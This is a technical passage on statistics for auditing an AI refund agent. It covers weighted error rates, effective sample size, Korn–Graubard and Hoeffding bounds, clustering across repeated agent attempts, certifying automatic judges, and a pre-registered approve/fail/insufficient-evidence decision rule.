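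The Hájek form can't produce an accuracy above 100%, and its estimates usually vary less when most outcomes are the same, as they are for an agent that is nearly always right. It has a small bias because its denominator also varies from sample to sample. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) notes that this bias shrinks quickly as data accumulate but may matter in small samples. It also notes that neither form always has the lower variance.

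The Horvitz–Thompson form is unbiased if the selection chances are right. It also suits proofs that hold at any sample size, because it is a plain average of independent terms. Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, use a version of it to decide from old logs whether, say, 99% of requests would stay within a cost limit under a new rule for choosing models. They show that the amount of data needed depends on which totals the operator keeps. If the log retains only the weighted results for requests within the limit, nobody can tell which choices caused the rare failures. In the family of cases they analyse, certification at the 99% level then takes on the order of 99 times as much data. Keeping two more totals, Σw and Σw² over all requests, restores the stronger certificate without new data. For a refund slice, it makes sense to store both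 totals for all checks and for the wrong decisions.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted observations have a large influence on it. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as an *effective sample size*, n_eff, which is the number of equally weighted, independent observations that would give the same precision.

To derive it, suppose the outcomes are independent, each has the same variance σ², and the weights are fixed. The variance of the weighted mean is:

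σ² × Σw² / (Σw)²

The variance of an ordinary mean of n_eff outcomes is σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the refund slice, Σw² is 40 × 1² + 20 × 5² = 540, so n_eff is 140²/540, or about 36.3. The 60 weighted checks are therefore worth about 36 checks chosen at random. The *design effect*, the factor by which the variance has grown, is 60/36.3, or about 1.65. Doubling every weight would leave both n_eff and the design effect unchanged, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the weights.

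Other kinds of weights can reduce n_eff much more. Weighting the 100 refunds in the severity example by their value leaves an n_eff of about 18, because ten refunds account for most of the money. Recency weights cap n_eff. If staff check ten cases a month and the weight halves every three months, n_eff can never exceed about 87, however many years of records the company keeps.

### Where Kish's formula fails

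The derivation gave every outcome the same variance, which isn't true of the refund slice. An outcome that goes wrong with probability p has variance p(1 − p). That is 0.09 for disputed cases and 0.0475 for routine ones, so the heavy weights fall on the less noisy group. Calculating the variance group by group gives:

(40/140)² × 0.09/40 + (100/140)² × 0.0475/20 = 0.0014

CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for users of the main US health and nutrition survey, defines effective sample size from the variance itself:

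n_eff = p(1 − p) / variance of the estimate, but never more than n

Here p is the weighted error rate of 0.064, and the result is about 43. Kish's 36 was too low, but it could also have been too high. The next table keeps the same weights and four disputed mistakes and varies only the number of mistakes among the 20 routine checks.

| Routine mistakes | Weighted error rate | n_eff from the variance | Kish's n_eff |
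|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 151, capped at 60 | 36 |
| 1 | 6.4% | 43 | 36 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 13.6% | 34 | 36 |

If there are two routine mistakes, both groups have an error rate of 10% and Kish's formula is exact. If there are none, the variance formula uses a routine error rate of zero, which 20 checks can't establish. The variance-based figure is better in principle, but in a thin slice one label can change it a great deal. The operator should calculate both figures and investigate any large difference.

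Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, states that Kish's formula assumes the chance of selection is unrelated to the outcome, and offers an approximation for when they are related. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* warns that Kish's measure is informative only in special circumstances, a limitation Kish noted in 1992.

These measures can also miss the benefit of checking a large part of the population. *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples* acknowledges this about both Spencer's measure and its own. Staff checked all 40 disputed refunds, so that part of the record has no sampling error. If the question concerned only the 140 past cases, the effective sample size would be about 60. But the operator wants to know about future refunds, and for that purpose the 40 disputes are only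 a sample, so 43 is the better figure.

Equal weights don't guarantee a useful sample. Elvira and colleagues give an example in which every weight is 1, so n_eff equals n however rare the event of interest is. As the event becomes rarer, the error relative to the true rate grows without limit. Sixty equally weighted checks of an agent with a 1% error rate would probably reveal no mistakes.

### Weights are not counts

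A case with a weight of 5 is still only one case that staff checked. If someone listed each routine check five times to get a table of 140 rows, the error rate would still be 6.4%, but a program that treats the rows as independent would report a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.1 points instead of 3.7. Kish's formula would not reveal the mistake, because 140 rows with a weight of 1 have an n_eff of 140. Elvira and colleagues criticise the formula for this in simulation methods that resample their data, where it can give the maximum value even if every observation is a copy of the same one.

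The same error can happen without any copying. Many statistical packages accept both sampling weights and *frequency weights*, which give the number of identical observations each row represents, and an analyst can easily choose the wrong option. A quick test is to multiply all the weights by ten. If the standard error shrinks, the program is treating the weights as counts.

### Extreme weights and clipping

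A single large weight can dominate the estimate. If 59 checks have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 50, n_eff is less than 5, and the weighted error rate is 46 percentage points higher if that one check finds an error than if it doesn't. In the certification problem that Bourigault and Bourigault study, the data needed grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

A common response is *clipping*, which replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. If the refund operator clips at 3, the weights sum to 100, n_eff rises from 36 to 45, and the error rate changes from 6.4% to 7.0%. Despite the higher n_eff, the estimate is now biased, because it describes a mix in which 40% of refunds are disputed, when the real share is 29%. More checks would not remove this bias. Clipping at 1 would bring back the unweighted error rate of 8.3% and an n_eff of 60.

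In this slice, clipping raises the agent's estimated error rate, which is the safer direction for a bias. For an agent that erred on 2% of disputed cases and 10% of routine ones, however, clipping would lower the estimate from 7.7% to 6.8%. An operator who clips should therefore set the limit in advance and report the result with and without it.

*Smoothing* is a less blunt alternative. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a standard curve to the largest weights and replaces them with values from the curve. It also estimates k, which measures how heavy the upper tail of the weights is. In its tests, the effective sample size was highly unreliable for raw weights when k was above 0.5, but remained useful for smoothed weights up to about 0.7. But estimating the shape of a tail takes a fair number of distinct weights, and the refund slice has only two.

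### Cases that no weight can represent

Weighting can make a rare kind of case count for more, but only if someone has labelled at least one. Suppose 15 of the 100 routine refunds were above $1,000 and staff never opened refunds that large. Each of the other 85 had a 20/85 chance of being checked, so each of the 20 routine checks should have a weight of 4.25. All the weights then add up to 125 instead of 140, and the difference is the 15 large refunds. Rescaling the weights to add up to 140 hides this gap and treats large refunds as if they went wrong as often as small ones.

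Without that assumption, the data allow a wide range of error rates. The checked groups account for about 8.25 weighted errors. If the agent got all 15 large refunds right, the error rate over the 140 cases would be 5.9%, and if it got them all wrong, 16.6%. Sampling error widens this range further. This problem is called *missing overlap*, and it can occur even when n_eff is large and the interval is narrow. The operator can label some of the missing cases or exclude them from the slice. If they are excluded, the agent must not decide them alone.

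### When the weights are estimates

Staff know the sampling chances for the refund checks, but a density ratio normally has to be estimated from data. With a few broad categories, this only requires counting. In the example with small and large refunds, the operator might estimate the live share of large ones from 50 recent requests. That estimate would have a standard error of about 7 points. Because accuracy differs by 10 points between the two groups, this would add about 0.7 points of uncertainty to the estimated accuracy. Counting more live requests, which need no labels, would reduce this added uncertainty, but labelling more test cases would not.

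When there are too many features to estimate the weights by counting cases, one standard method is to train a classifier to distinguish test cases from live ones and convert its probabilities into weights. Small errors in those probabilities can become large errors in the weights, especially where test cases are scarce. An interval that treats the estimated weights as exact will then be too narrow. Resampling both datasets and re-estimating the weights each time captures some of the missing uncertainty, but it can't show whether a relevant feature was left out of the classifier.

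Joo and Klabjan look for weights that give the right accuracy for whole groups of predictions, rather than estimating every ratio accurately. They sort predictions into groups by score and give all the inputs in a bin the same weight. For each group, they calculate accuracy once directly from the labelled test cases and once through the weights and the unlabelled live cases, then choose the weights that make the two figures agree. When they compared 720 sets of weights on one set of images, the errors on labelled and unlabelled data had a correlation of 0.8, so the error on labelled data is a reasonable guide to the error on unlabelled data. Across their experiments, calibration improved by 22% on average over the best earlier methods. The method assumes that accuracy is about the same for all the cases in a group, and it still needs overlap.

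### A working system at Pinterest

Pinterest has run its measurement system daily for more than a year, with typical samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area. Violations are rare, so a sample drawn in proportion to views would contain few of them. Dobi and colleagues therefore sample items with chances proportional to:

views^ν × (risk^γ + ε)

Here, risk is a score from the platform's existing safety models. The production settings are ν = 1 and γ = 1, so an item with twice the views or about twice the risk has twice the chance of selection on each draw. The small constant ε keeps every chance above zero, and items without a risk score get a typical one so that new content can still be selected. A language model labels the sampled items under written instructions, without using the risk score as a label, and people recheck a random subset.

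The system then divides each item's views by its chance of selection and takes a weighted average of the labels. For slices such as one country or the search page, it uses the exact view count from the logs as the denominator when available, and the sum of the weights otherwise. One daily sample can therefore serve many slices, though small slices will contain few labelled items.

To get a 95% interval, the system calculates a residual for each sampled item:

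views × (label − estimated rate) / chance of selection

The spread of these residuals gives the standard error, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The residuals depend on the labels as well as the weights, so the interval avoids the main flaw in Kish's formula. The same calculation for the 60 refund checks gives an effective sample size of about 42, close to the earlier 43.

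Pinterest's dashboards also show Kish's n_eff, and a simulation by Dobi and colleagues shows how misleading it can be on its own. They created 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violations, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ. The last column below converts their interval widths into the approximate number of randomly chosen views that would give the same precision.

| γ | Kish's n_eff | Interval width, relative to γ = 0 | Equivalent random views |
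|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 4,300 | 0.54 | 34,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.46 | 47,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.6 | 4,000 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 cuts Kish's n_eff by more than half, but the interval becomes almost twice as precise because the sample contains nearly four times as many violations. At γ = 4, violations make up a fifth of the sample, but a few very large weights make the estimate unreliable. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violations, with some margin in n_eff.

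The simulations also included a less accurate risk score, as might happen when content changes and the model behind the score doesn't. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals became 27% wider with moderate deterioration and 63% wider with severe. Kish's n_eff stayed at 43% of the sample in the moderate case and rose to 49% in the severe one, because it doesn't account for how many violations the sample contains. The dashboards therefore show the number of violations found alongside n_eff. These figures all come from simulated data. Pinterest hasn't published n_eff values from production, although it reports that risk-based sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

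The refund operator has far fewer labels but can copy some of these habits, such as recording each case's chance of being checked, keeping that chance above zero and reporting the number of mistakes next to n_eff. When an estimate moves unexpectedly, Pinterest also has an expert recheck the violations that influence it most. In the refund slice, that would be the one routine mistake. If the checker was wrong about it, the error rate would fall from 6.4% to 2.9%. Rechecking only the mistakes would bias the error rate in the agent's favor, so someone should also recheck some of the 19 routine decisions marked correct. Each one found to be wrong would add 3.6 points to the error rate.

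## Confidence bounds for weighted and correlated data

The refund agent's weighted error rate is 6.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. A two-sided version of the declared bound allows error rates from 3% to 13%, and a one-sided version allows anything up to 13%. Whether the data show that the slice meets either limit depends on the interval that the auditor puts around the 6.4%. These are the 95% limits from five methods:

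| Method | Two-sided interval | One-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −0.9% to 13.7% | 12.6% |
| Bootstrap | 0.7% to 15.0% | 13.6% |
| Wilson | 2.1% to 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Korn–Graubard | 1.2% to 18.3% | 16.3% |
| Hoeffding | 0% to 29.0% | 26.7% |

A one-sided upper limit is lower than the upper end of a two-sided interval because it allocates the whole 5% risk to the upper end instead of splitting it between both ends. Of the five methods, only the normal approximation gives a one-sided limit below 13%, and it is the least reliable with so few mistakes.

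All five are intervals for the share of wrong decisions. Every score here is 0.92, so the calibration gap is 0.08 minus the error rate, and each interval can be converted to an interval for the gap. The Korn–Graubard interval, for example, becomes a gap between −0.10 and +0.07, compared with the declared −0.05 to +0.05.

### The normal approximation

This is the interval that most software prints by default:

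estimate ± z × standard error

Here z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided limit. The method assumes the estimate follows a bell curve around the true value, which is roughly right for many independent checks with plenty of mistakes among them.

The refund slice has five mistakes, and the interval's lower end is an impossible −0.9%. The upper end is also too low, because when the estimated error rate is small, the true rate can be further above it than below it. If the true error rate were 13% for both disputed and routine refunds, staff would still see a weighted rate of 6.4% or less about 13% of the time. A procedure that approves the slice on this result therefore carries a much larger risk than the declared 5%.

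Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals from the normal approximation miss the true value. They simulated 80,000 test sets with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. This happened with real models on a 20-question test of tool use, and it will often happen when a good agent handles a thin slice.

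### Clopper–Pearson and Wilson

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the bell curve by using exact binomial probabilities. If staff find k mistakes in n equally weighted, independent checks, the limits are:

upper limit = the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have probability δ/2

lower limit = the error rate at which k or more mistakes would have probability δ/2

For the disputed refunds alone, with 4 mistakes in 40, this gives 2.8% to 23.7%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for any n and any true rate. Because k can only be a whole number, coverage is usually above 95% and the interval is wider than necessary.

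The Wilson interval also starts from a bell curve, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate error rate instead of from the observed one:

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p(1−p) + z²/(4n))

Here p = k/n. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and always gives it some width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this interval, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. Their advice makes sense for reporting a benchmark score, but an operator deciding whether to remove human review may prefer the wider Clopper–Pearson interval, since its errors mostly lead to more checking.

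### Korn–Graubard

Neither formula accepts weights. Korn and Graubard's solution, which CDC uses for its health survey, is to put an effective sample size into Clopper–Pearson in place of n, and to replace the number of mistakes with that sample size times the weighted error rate. The result need not be a whole number, so the limits come from the beta distribution, which agrees with the binomial calculation at whole numbers:

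upper limit = the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n* − k)

lower limit = the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n* − k + 1)

where k = n* × weighted error rate, and

n* = n_eff × (t with n − 1 degrees of freedom / t with d degrees of freedom)², but never more than n

The t values replace 1.96 when the variance is an estimate, and d is the number of independent sampling units minus the number of groups staff drew them from. In the refund slice, each check is its own unit and there are two groups, so d is 58 and the correction changes almost nothing. The correction matters when there are few units. If 60 checks came from only ten customers in two groups, d would be 8 and n* would shrink by a quarter.

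For the refund slice, n* is about 43 and k is 2.77, which gives an interval of 1.2% to 18.3%. So the agent could be clearly better than its scores imply or more than twice as bad. With Kish's lower n_eff of 36, the interval is 1.0% to 19.8%.

This version lacks Clopper–Pearson's guarantee because the weighted error rate is not a binomial count divided by 43, and the 43 is an estimate. An auditor who wants a guarantee with no approximation can calculate an exact upper limit for each group at 97.5% confidence, then average the two limits, weighted by each group's share of the cases. The limits are 23.7% for disputed refunds and 24.9% for routine ones, so with at least 95% confidence the slice's error rate is no higher than about 24.5%. This is well above Korn–Graubard's one-sided 16.3%, partly because it allows for both samples understating their groups' error rates at once.

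### Why survey intervals miss

Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested these methods on simulated surveys. Each population had 10,000 people in four groups, with clusters of one, three, five or seven people. They varied the sample size from 30 to 280, the true proportion from 5% to 30%, the similarity of people in the same cluster, and the way sampling rates differed between groups. They drew 10,000 samples for each of the 648 combinations.

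When they estimated n_eff from each sample, as an auditor would, all of the intervals contained the true value less often than they should with clustered data. They then gave each formula the true n_eff, which a real auditor never knows. The normal approximation still did badly, but the other intervals mostly contained the true value about as often as they should, with Clopper–Pearson exceeding its target. They conclude that uncertainty in n_eff is the main cause of the shortfall, at least for intervals that work well on simple random samples.

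In the refund slice, for example, the error rate without the one routine mistake would be 2.9% and the variance-based n_eff would be at its cap of 60, as calculated earlier. Korn–Graubard's upper limit would then fall from 18.3% to 10.8%, well within the bound. But 20 routine checks with no errors are consistent with a routine error rate of nearly 14%. Kish's effective sample size of 36, which ignores the labels, would give an upper limit of 14.6%. In a thin slice, it is therefore sensible to use the smaller of the two effective sample sizes.

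Franco and colleagues got better results with a simplified variance formula that assumes the same correlation in every cluster. That assumption is rarely true, and the resulting n_eff was sometimes biased by 20% or 30%, but it varied less from sample to sample. The intervals became 6.9% wider on average and contained the true value more often. For calculating the interval, they prefer the Wilson and uniform-prior Bayesian methods, and would use Clopper–Pearson only where caution is the priority. They also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, so their study provides no evidence about slices where staff found no mistakes.

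### Hoeffding's inequality

Some bounds hold for any sample size without assuming a bell curve or a binomial count. Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent observations that each lie in a known range. Write a for each check's share of the total weight, w/Σw. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the weighted average misses its true value by t or more is at most:

2 exp(−2t² / Σa²)

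The sum Σa² equals Σw²/(Σw)², which is one divided by Kish's n_eff. Setting the whole expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n_eff))

For the refund slice, this is √(3.69/72.6), or 22.5 percentage points. Kish's formula is exact here, though it was only approximate for the variance, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the outcomes. The interval is so wide for the same reason. It allows for the worst case, in which outcomes vary as much as a coin toss, but the outcomes of an agent that is right more than 90% of the time vary far less.

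An *empirical Bernstein* bound uses the variance in the sample to get a narrower interval. Maurer (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, improved the constants in such bounds. For n independent, equally weighted outcomes between 0 and 1 with sample variance V, the usual one-sided form is:

true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The first added term shrinks as the sample variance falls, and the second allows for the sample variance being below the true variance. With 60 equal weights and five mistakes, the terms are 9.8 and 14.6 points, so the margin is 24 points, compared with 16 for a one-sided Hoeffding limit on the same data. At an error rate near 6%, empirical Bernstein gives the narrower margin only above roughly 240 checks. Unequal weights raise that threshold, because one heavily weighted mistake can move the average a long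 way. With the refund weights, the second term alone would be about 31 points.

### Random and estimated weights

The derivation above treated the weights as fixed. That is correct for the refund checks because staff decided in advance to check 40 disputed refunds and 20 routine ones. If they had drawn 60 cases at random instead, the total weight would have varied with the mix they drew. The average would then be a ratio of two random quantities, and its error would depend on both.

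*Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) handles this by proving a separate lower bound for the sum of the weights. For independent, non-negative weights W, the probability that the sum falls short of its expected value by g or more is at most exp(−g²/(2ΣE[W²])). Suppose each of the 60 checks had a two-thirds chance of being a disputed refund with weight 1 and a one-third chance of being a routine one with weight 5. The expected total would still be 140, but the bound guarantees only a total of at least 83 with 95% confidence. The weighted number of mistakes then needs its own bound, and the two bounds share the permitted failure probability.

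Very large weights are also a problem, because many inequalities need a limit on the largest possible value. *Efron-Stein PAC-Bayesian Inequalities* (2019) notes that some of these inequalities would require clipping the weights, while dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate stable even if the weights have no upper limit. The paper's bound depends on a quantity closely related to effective sample size, and the auditor has to know the rule that generated the weights to calculate the bound.

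Estimated weights are harder to handle because bounds on sampling error do not account for errors in the weights. If the auditor can put a limit on how large those errors are, they can widen the interval to allow for them. Suppose routine refunds will make up 75% of future cases instead of 71.4%. Moving 3.6% of the total weight from one group to another can change the error rate by at most 3.6 points, whatever the outcomes are. Extending a fixed-weight interval by 3.6 points at each end therefore covers the weighting error. For these data, the change would be only about 0.2 points, because the two groups' observed error rates differ by five points.

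### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by repeating the sampling process on the data already collected. For the refund slice, a computer draws 40 checks from the 40 disputed checks on file and 20 from the 20 routine checks, both with replacement, then calculates the weighted error rate. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates runs from 0.7% to 15.0%.

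The bootstrap handles weights, ratios and most measures of calibration without a new formula for each, but it can only resample the checks staff have already made. If the 20 routine checks contained no mistake, every resample would give a routine error rate of exactly zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals, like normal ones, contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Taking more resamples doesn't help, because they all draw on the same small sample.

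### When scores vary

For an agent with several different scores, the calibration gap no longer follows from the error rate alone. But the system records a score for every case, including the ones nobody checks, so the auditor knows the mean score of the whole slice without any labels. The gap is then:

Δ = 1 − error rate − mean score

Only the error rate is uncertain, and the auditor can put a Korn–Graubard interval around it as before. If the agent acts only above a threshold, the calculation should use only cases above it. The mean score of future cases may differ slightly from the past mean, but collecting more scores takes almost no effort.

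An auditor can instead take the weighted average of y − s and apply the normal approximation or the bootstrap to it. This gives narrower intervals if the scores reliably separate likely successes from likely failures, because y − s then varies less than y. The intervals would not be narrower for the updated refund agent with scores of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, because the variance is 0.116 for y − s and 0.113 for y alone.

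Hoeffding's inequality also applies to y − s, but the range is wider. If scores lie between a and b, the difference runs from −b to 1 − a, a range of 1 + b − a. For the updated agent the range is 1.28, so the half-width would grow from 22.5 to about 29 points with the same weights.

### Several attempts at one task

All these methods assume that the checks, or at least groups of checks, are independent. Agent data often break this assumption because people run an agent many times on the same task or compare several agents on one set of tasks. Refunds can also be related if one customer submits several similar requests.

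Suppose there are m attempts at one task. Each outcome has variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent attempts would have a variance of σ²/m, so the design effect from clustering is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If there are several tasks with m attempts each, n_eff is the total number of attempts divided by the same factor. When ρ is 0, each attempt counts fully. When ρ is 1, all attempts at a task succeed or fail together, so each task counts as one observation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes ρ as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks, with the rest coming from the agent's inconsistency on the same task.

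Even a small correlation matters if the clusters are large. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* discusses surveys that visit 30 places and interview 30 people in each. In such a survey, a correlation of only about 0.03 gives a design effect of 2, which halves the effective sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions, as clusters. At roughly 860 questions per subject, a correlation of 0.01 would give a design effect of nearly 10. In that analysis, three comparisons between neighbouring models in the top ten largely accounted for the results that became inconclusive after correcting for clustering. The paper also puts bootstrap intervals around the design effects, because 14 clusters provide little information about ρ.

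Correlations tend to be much higher for agents. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated workplaces, ρ was 0.48. With five attempts per task, that would make the design effect 2.9. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran five attempts at each of 15 tasks and found that intervals based on tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treated the attempts as independent. With only 15 tasks, even the task-based intervals are approximate.

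Adding attempts to the same tasks soon stops helping, because the effective number of observations per task approaches 1/ρ as m grows and can't exceed it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit when language models rated an item repeatedly. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

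Suppose the 60 refund checks came from only 15 customers with four requests each, and ten of those customers had disputed refunds while five had routine ones. With a correlation of 0.25 between requests from the same customer, the design effect from clustering would be 1.75. Dividing the earlier n_eff of 43 by 1.75 gives about 25, and the Korn–Graubard correction for having only 15 independent units lowers it to 21. The upper limit on the error rate would rise from 18% to 26%.

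Bowyer and colleagues also tested a common correction that adds the covariances within each cluster to the normal approximation's variance. The corrected intervals were still unreliable in small samples. Only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each task worked at every sample size. That model used the same assumptions that generated the simulated data, so it may do less well on real tasks.

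### Certifying an automatic judge

Gan and colleagues, who certify the share of agent attempts that an automatic judge can decide alone within an error budget, tested their method on seven collections with repeated attempts at the same tasks:

| Collection | Attempts | Tasks | ρ | Design effect | Certified automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use dialogues | 1,280 | 84 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 30% |
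| Terminal sessions | 520 | 13 | 0.43 | 17.6 | 37% |
| Live websites | 200 | 68 | 0.49 | 2.2 | 59% |
| Simulated web tasks, weak agents | 512 | 32 | 0.80 | 13.0 | 84% |
| Simulated web tasks, frontier agents | 256 | 32 | 0.81 | 6.7 | 76% |
| Code repair | 899 | 382 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Multilingual code repair | 21 | 7 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 62% |

The last column uses their own method with a 10% budget and judges they trained. It covers only decisions to reject an attempt as a failure, so an error is a success that the judge rejected. In the terminal sessions, 40 attempts at a task carry about as much information as two independent attempts.

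The usual certificate puts a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the judge's error rate as if all attempts were independent. For the weak web agents, with an error budget of 20%, the judge could decide 98% of attempts alone under this certificate. Gan and colleagues then resampled whole tasks 3,000 times and recalculated the error rate. It exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the resamples, although the certificate was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time. With a 10% budget, the share of resamples over budget was 6.9%, and for the other collections it was never above 3.2%.

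The 98% is less impressive than it sounds. Only 16% of these attempts succeeded, so a judge could reject nearly everything and still have an error rate of around 15%. The certificate required a precise estimate of that rate, but with a design effect of 13, the 512 attempts provided only about as much information as 39 independent ones.

The resampling test shows how much the error rate would vary across similar sets of tasks, starting from the observed data. It doesn't prove that the usual certificate fails that often. In simulations where Gan and colleagues knew the true error rate, the usual certificate almost never exceeded its budget, even in three scenarios designed to make it fail. They attribute this to the very strict confidence level used for each threshold, which allows for testing 40 thresholds. An operator who tests only one threshold doesn't get this protection. With a design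 effect of 13, the true standard error is 3.6 times the assumed one, and by the normal approximation a one-sided 95% limit would fail about a third of the time.

### Resampling tasks instead of attempts

Their alternative is a bootstrap that keeps all the attempts at a task together:

1. Set 40 candidate thresholds at fixed percentiles of the judge's scores.
2. For each threshold, count how many attempts the judge would reject in each task and how many of those were really successes.
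3. Draw as many tasks as there are in the data, with replacement. Divide the total number of wrong rejections by the total number of rejections, and repeat this many times.
4. Certify the threshold if 99.875% of the resampled error rates are within the budget. This is 1 − 0.05/40, which allows for testing 40 thresholds.
5. Use the certified threshold that lets the judge decide the most attempts.

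Allowing for all 40 thresholds is necessary because choosing the best-looking one favours lucky results. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, similarly explains that using a test set to choose between models biases the set's error estimate for the chosen model. Gan and colleagues also set thresholds on one group of tasks and measured errors on another. With a 10% budget, the judge wrongly rejected about 3% to 4% on live websites and 1% in tool-use dialogues.

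The simulations covered 20 to 500 tasks and correlations from 0.1 to 0.8, with 300 trials of each combination. The true error rate exceeded the budget in at most 1% of trials. The theory guarantees only that the method becomes accurate as the number of tasks grows, so the simulations are evidence, but not proof, that it works for a finite number of tasks.

The methods that do have such a proof were too cautious to certify anything on any of the seven collections. One keeps a single attempt per task and applies Clopper–Pearson, and another applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average error in each task. An approximate method, which divides the sample size by the design effect before applying Clopper–Pearson, also certified nothing at a 10% budget. With one attempt per task and 40 thresholds, the judge would need to reject attempts at 64 different tasks without a mistake for any threshold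 to be certified, and most of the collections had far fewer tasks. For one threshold fixed in advance, 29 would be enough. In the simulations, the single-attempt method came close to the bootstrap once there were 500 tasks.

Certification also depended on the judge. A trained model with 4 billion parameters could reject 30% of tool-use attempts and 59% of live-website attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol could reject 70% of the website attempts but none of the tool-use attempts, because it ranked the latter less accurately. Across the seven collections, the agents' failure rate and the untrained judge's ranking ability together predicted most of the variation in the certified rate, although seven data points are too few to establish a general rule. All results came from a single training run for each judge.

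Letting the judge accept attempts as successes was much harder. With a 10% error budget, no collection allowed any automatic acceptance, and at 20% only the tool-use dialogues did. This matters for the refund operator, whose agent's actions stand unless someone reverses them. The study mainly shows that a judge can save people from reviewing failures.

The bootstrap also still cannot account for errors absent from the sample. On the multilingual code repairs, it certified the judge to reject 13 of 21 attempts from only seven tasks, probably because none of the 13 rejections was wrong. Gan and colleagues exclude this result because they validated the method only down to 20 tasks. Even if all 13 attempts were independent, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the error rate would be 21%, twice the budget.

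## When the evidence is too thin: the decision rule

The Korn–Graubard interval for the refund agent's calibration gap, −0.10 to +0.07, extends past the declared bound of ±0.05 at both ends, so the true gap could be acceptable or unacceptable. The operator needs a rule that prevents approval of the slice merely because the estimate of +0.016 is well inside the bound or because nobody has found anything wrong.

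### The rule

1. Before looking at any results, fix the slice, the calibration error to estimate, the bound ε, the confidence level 1 − δ and the interval method.
2. Calculate the interval for the gap, from L to U.
3. Approve the slice if L ≥ −ε and U ≤ ε.
4. Fail the slice if U < −ε or L > ε.
5. Otherwise report insufficient evidence and refuse automated action.

Under a one-sided bound, the slice is approved if the lower limit for the gap is at least −ε and fails if the upper limit is below −ε. For an error that can't be negative, such as the largest bin gap, the slice is approved if the upper limit is at most ε and fails if the lower limit is above ε.

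The refund slice gets the third verdict under both versions. For the one-sided bound, the Korn–Graubard limit is 16.3%, above the permitted 13%. The normal approximation gives 12.6%, which would have led to approval, so the operator can't be allowed to choose the method afterwards.

Some software has a different default from the one in Step 5. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) presents a procedure for certifying when people can rely on early advice about how to change an automated decision, such as a refused loan. If no threshold can be certified, the procedure selects the strictest one and marks the result as infeasible. That would be a poor default for an agent that acts alone, because even the strictest threshold may release some cases that nobody has shown to be safe.

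### Approving on the estimate alone

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) shows what can happen when people skip the interval. The study used 5,037 intensive-care alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and about 71% of them were false. The system suppresses an alarm, keeps it or defers it to a person. The goal is for genuine alarms to make up less than a set share of the suppressed ones.

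They trained the system 15 times on different divisions of the data and compared ways of choosing a threshold to keep the error rate within 5%. The simplest was to take the largest threshold whose observed error rate was within 5%. This produced a threshold in all 15 runs, but in 10 of them the error rate on new data was above 5%. When they instead required an exact upper confidence limit on the error rate to be below 5%, adjusted for having tried 59 thresholds, 14 runs produced a threshold, and the error rate on new data stayed within 5% in all 14.

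The stricter method suppressed 57% of the false alarms, while the simple method suppressed 83%. With a limit of 2%, the simple method found a threshold in 13 of 15 runs, but seven of those runs exceeded the limit. The stricter method found no threshold in any run.

### Passing a test for miscalibration

A more sophisticated shortcut is to approve the slice if a statistical test finds no miscalibration. Such a test assumes perfect calibration and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With little data, hardly any result is surprising enough, so the test can miss real miscalibration.

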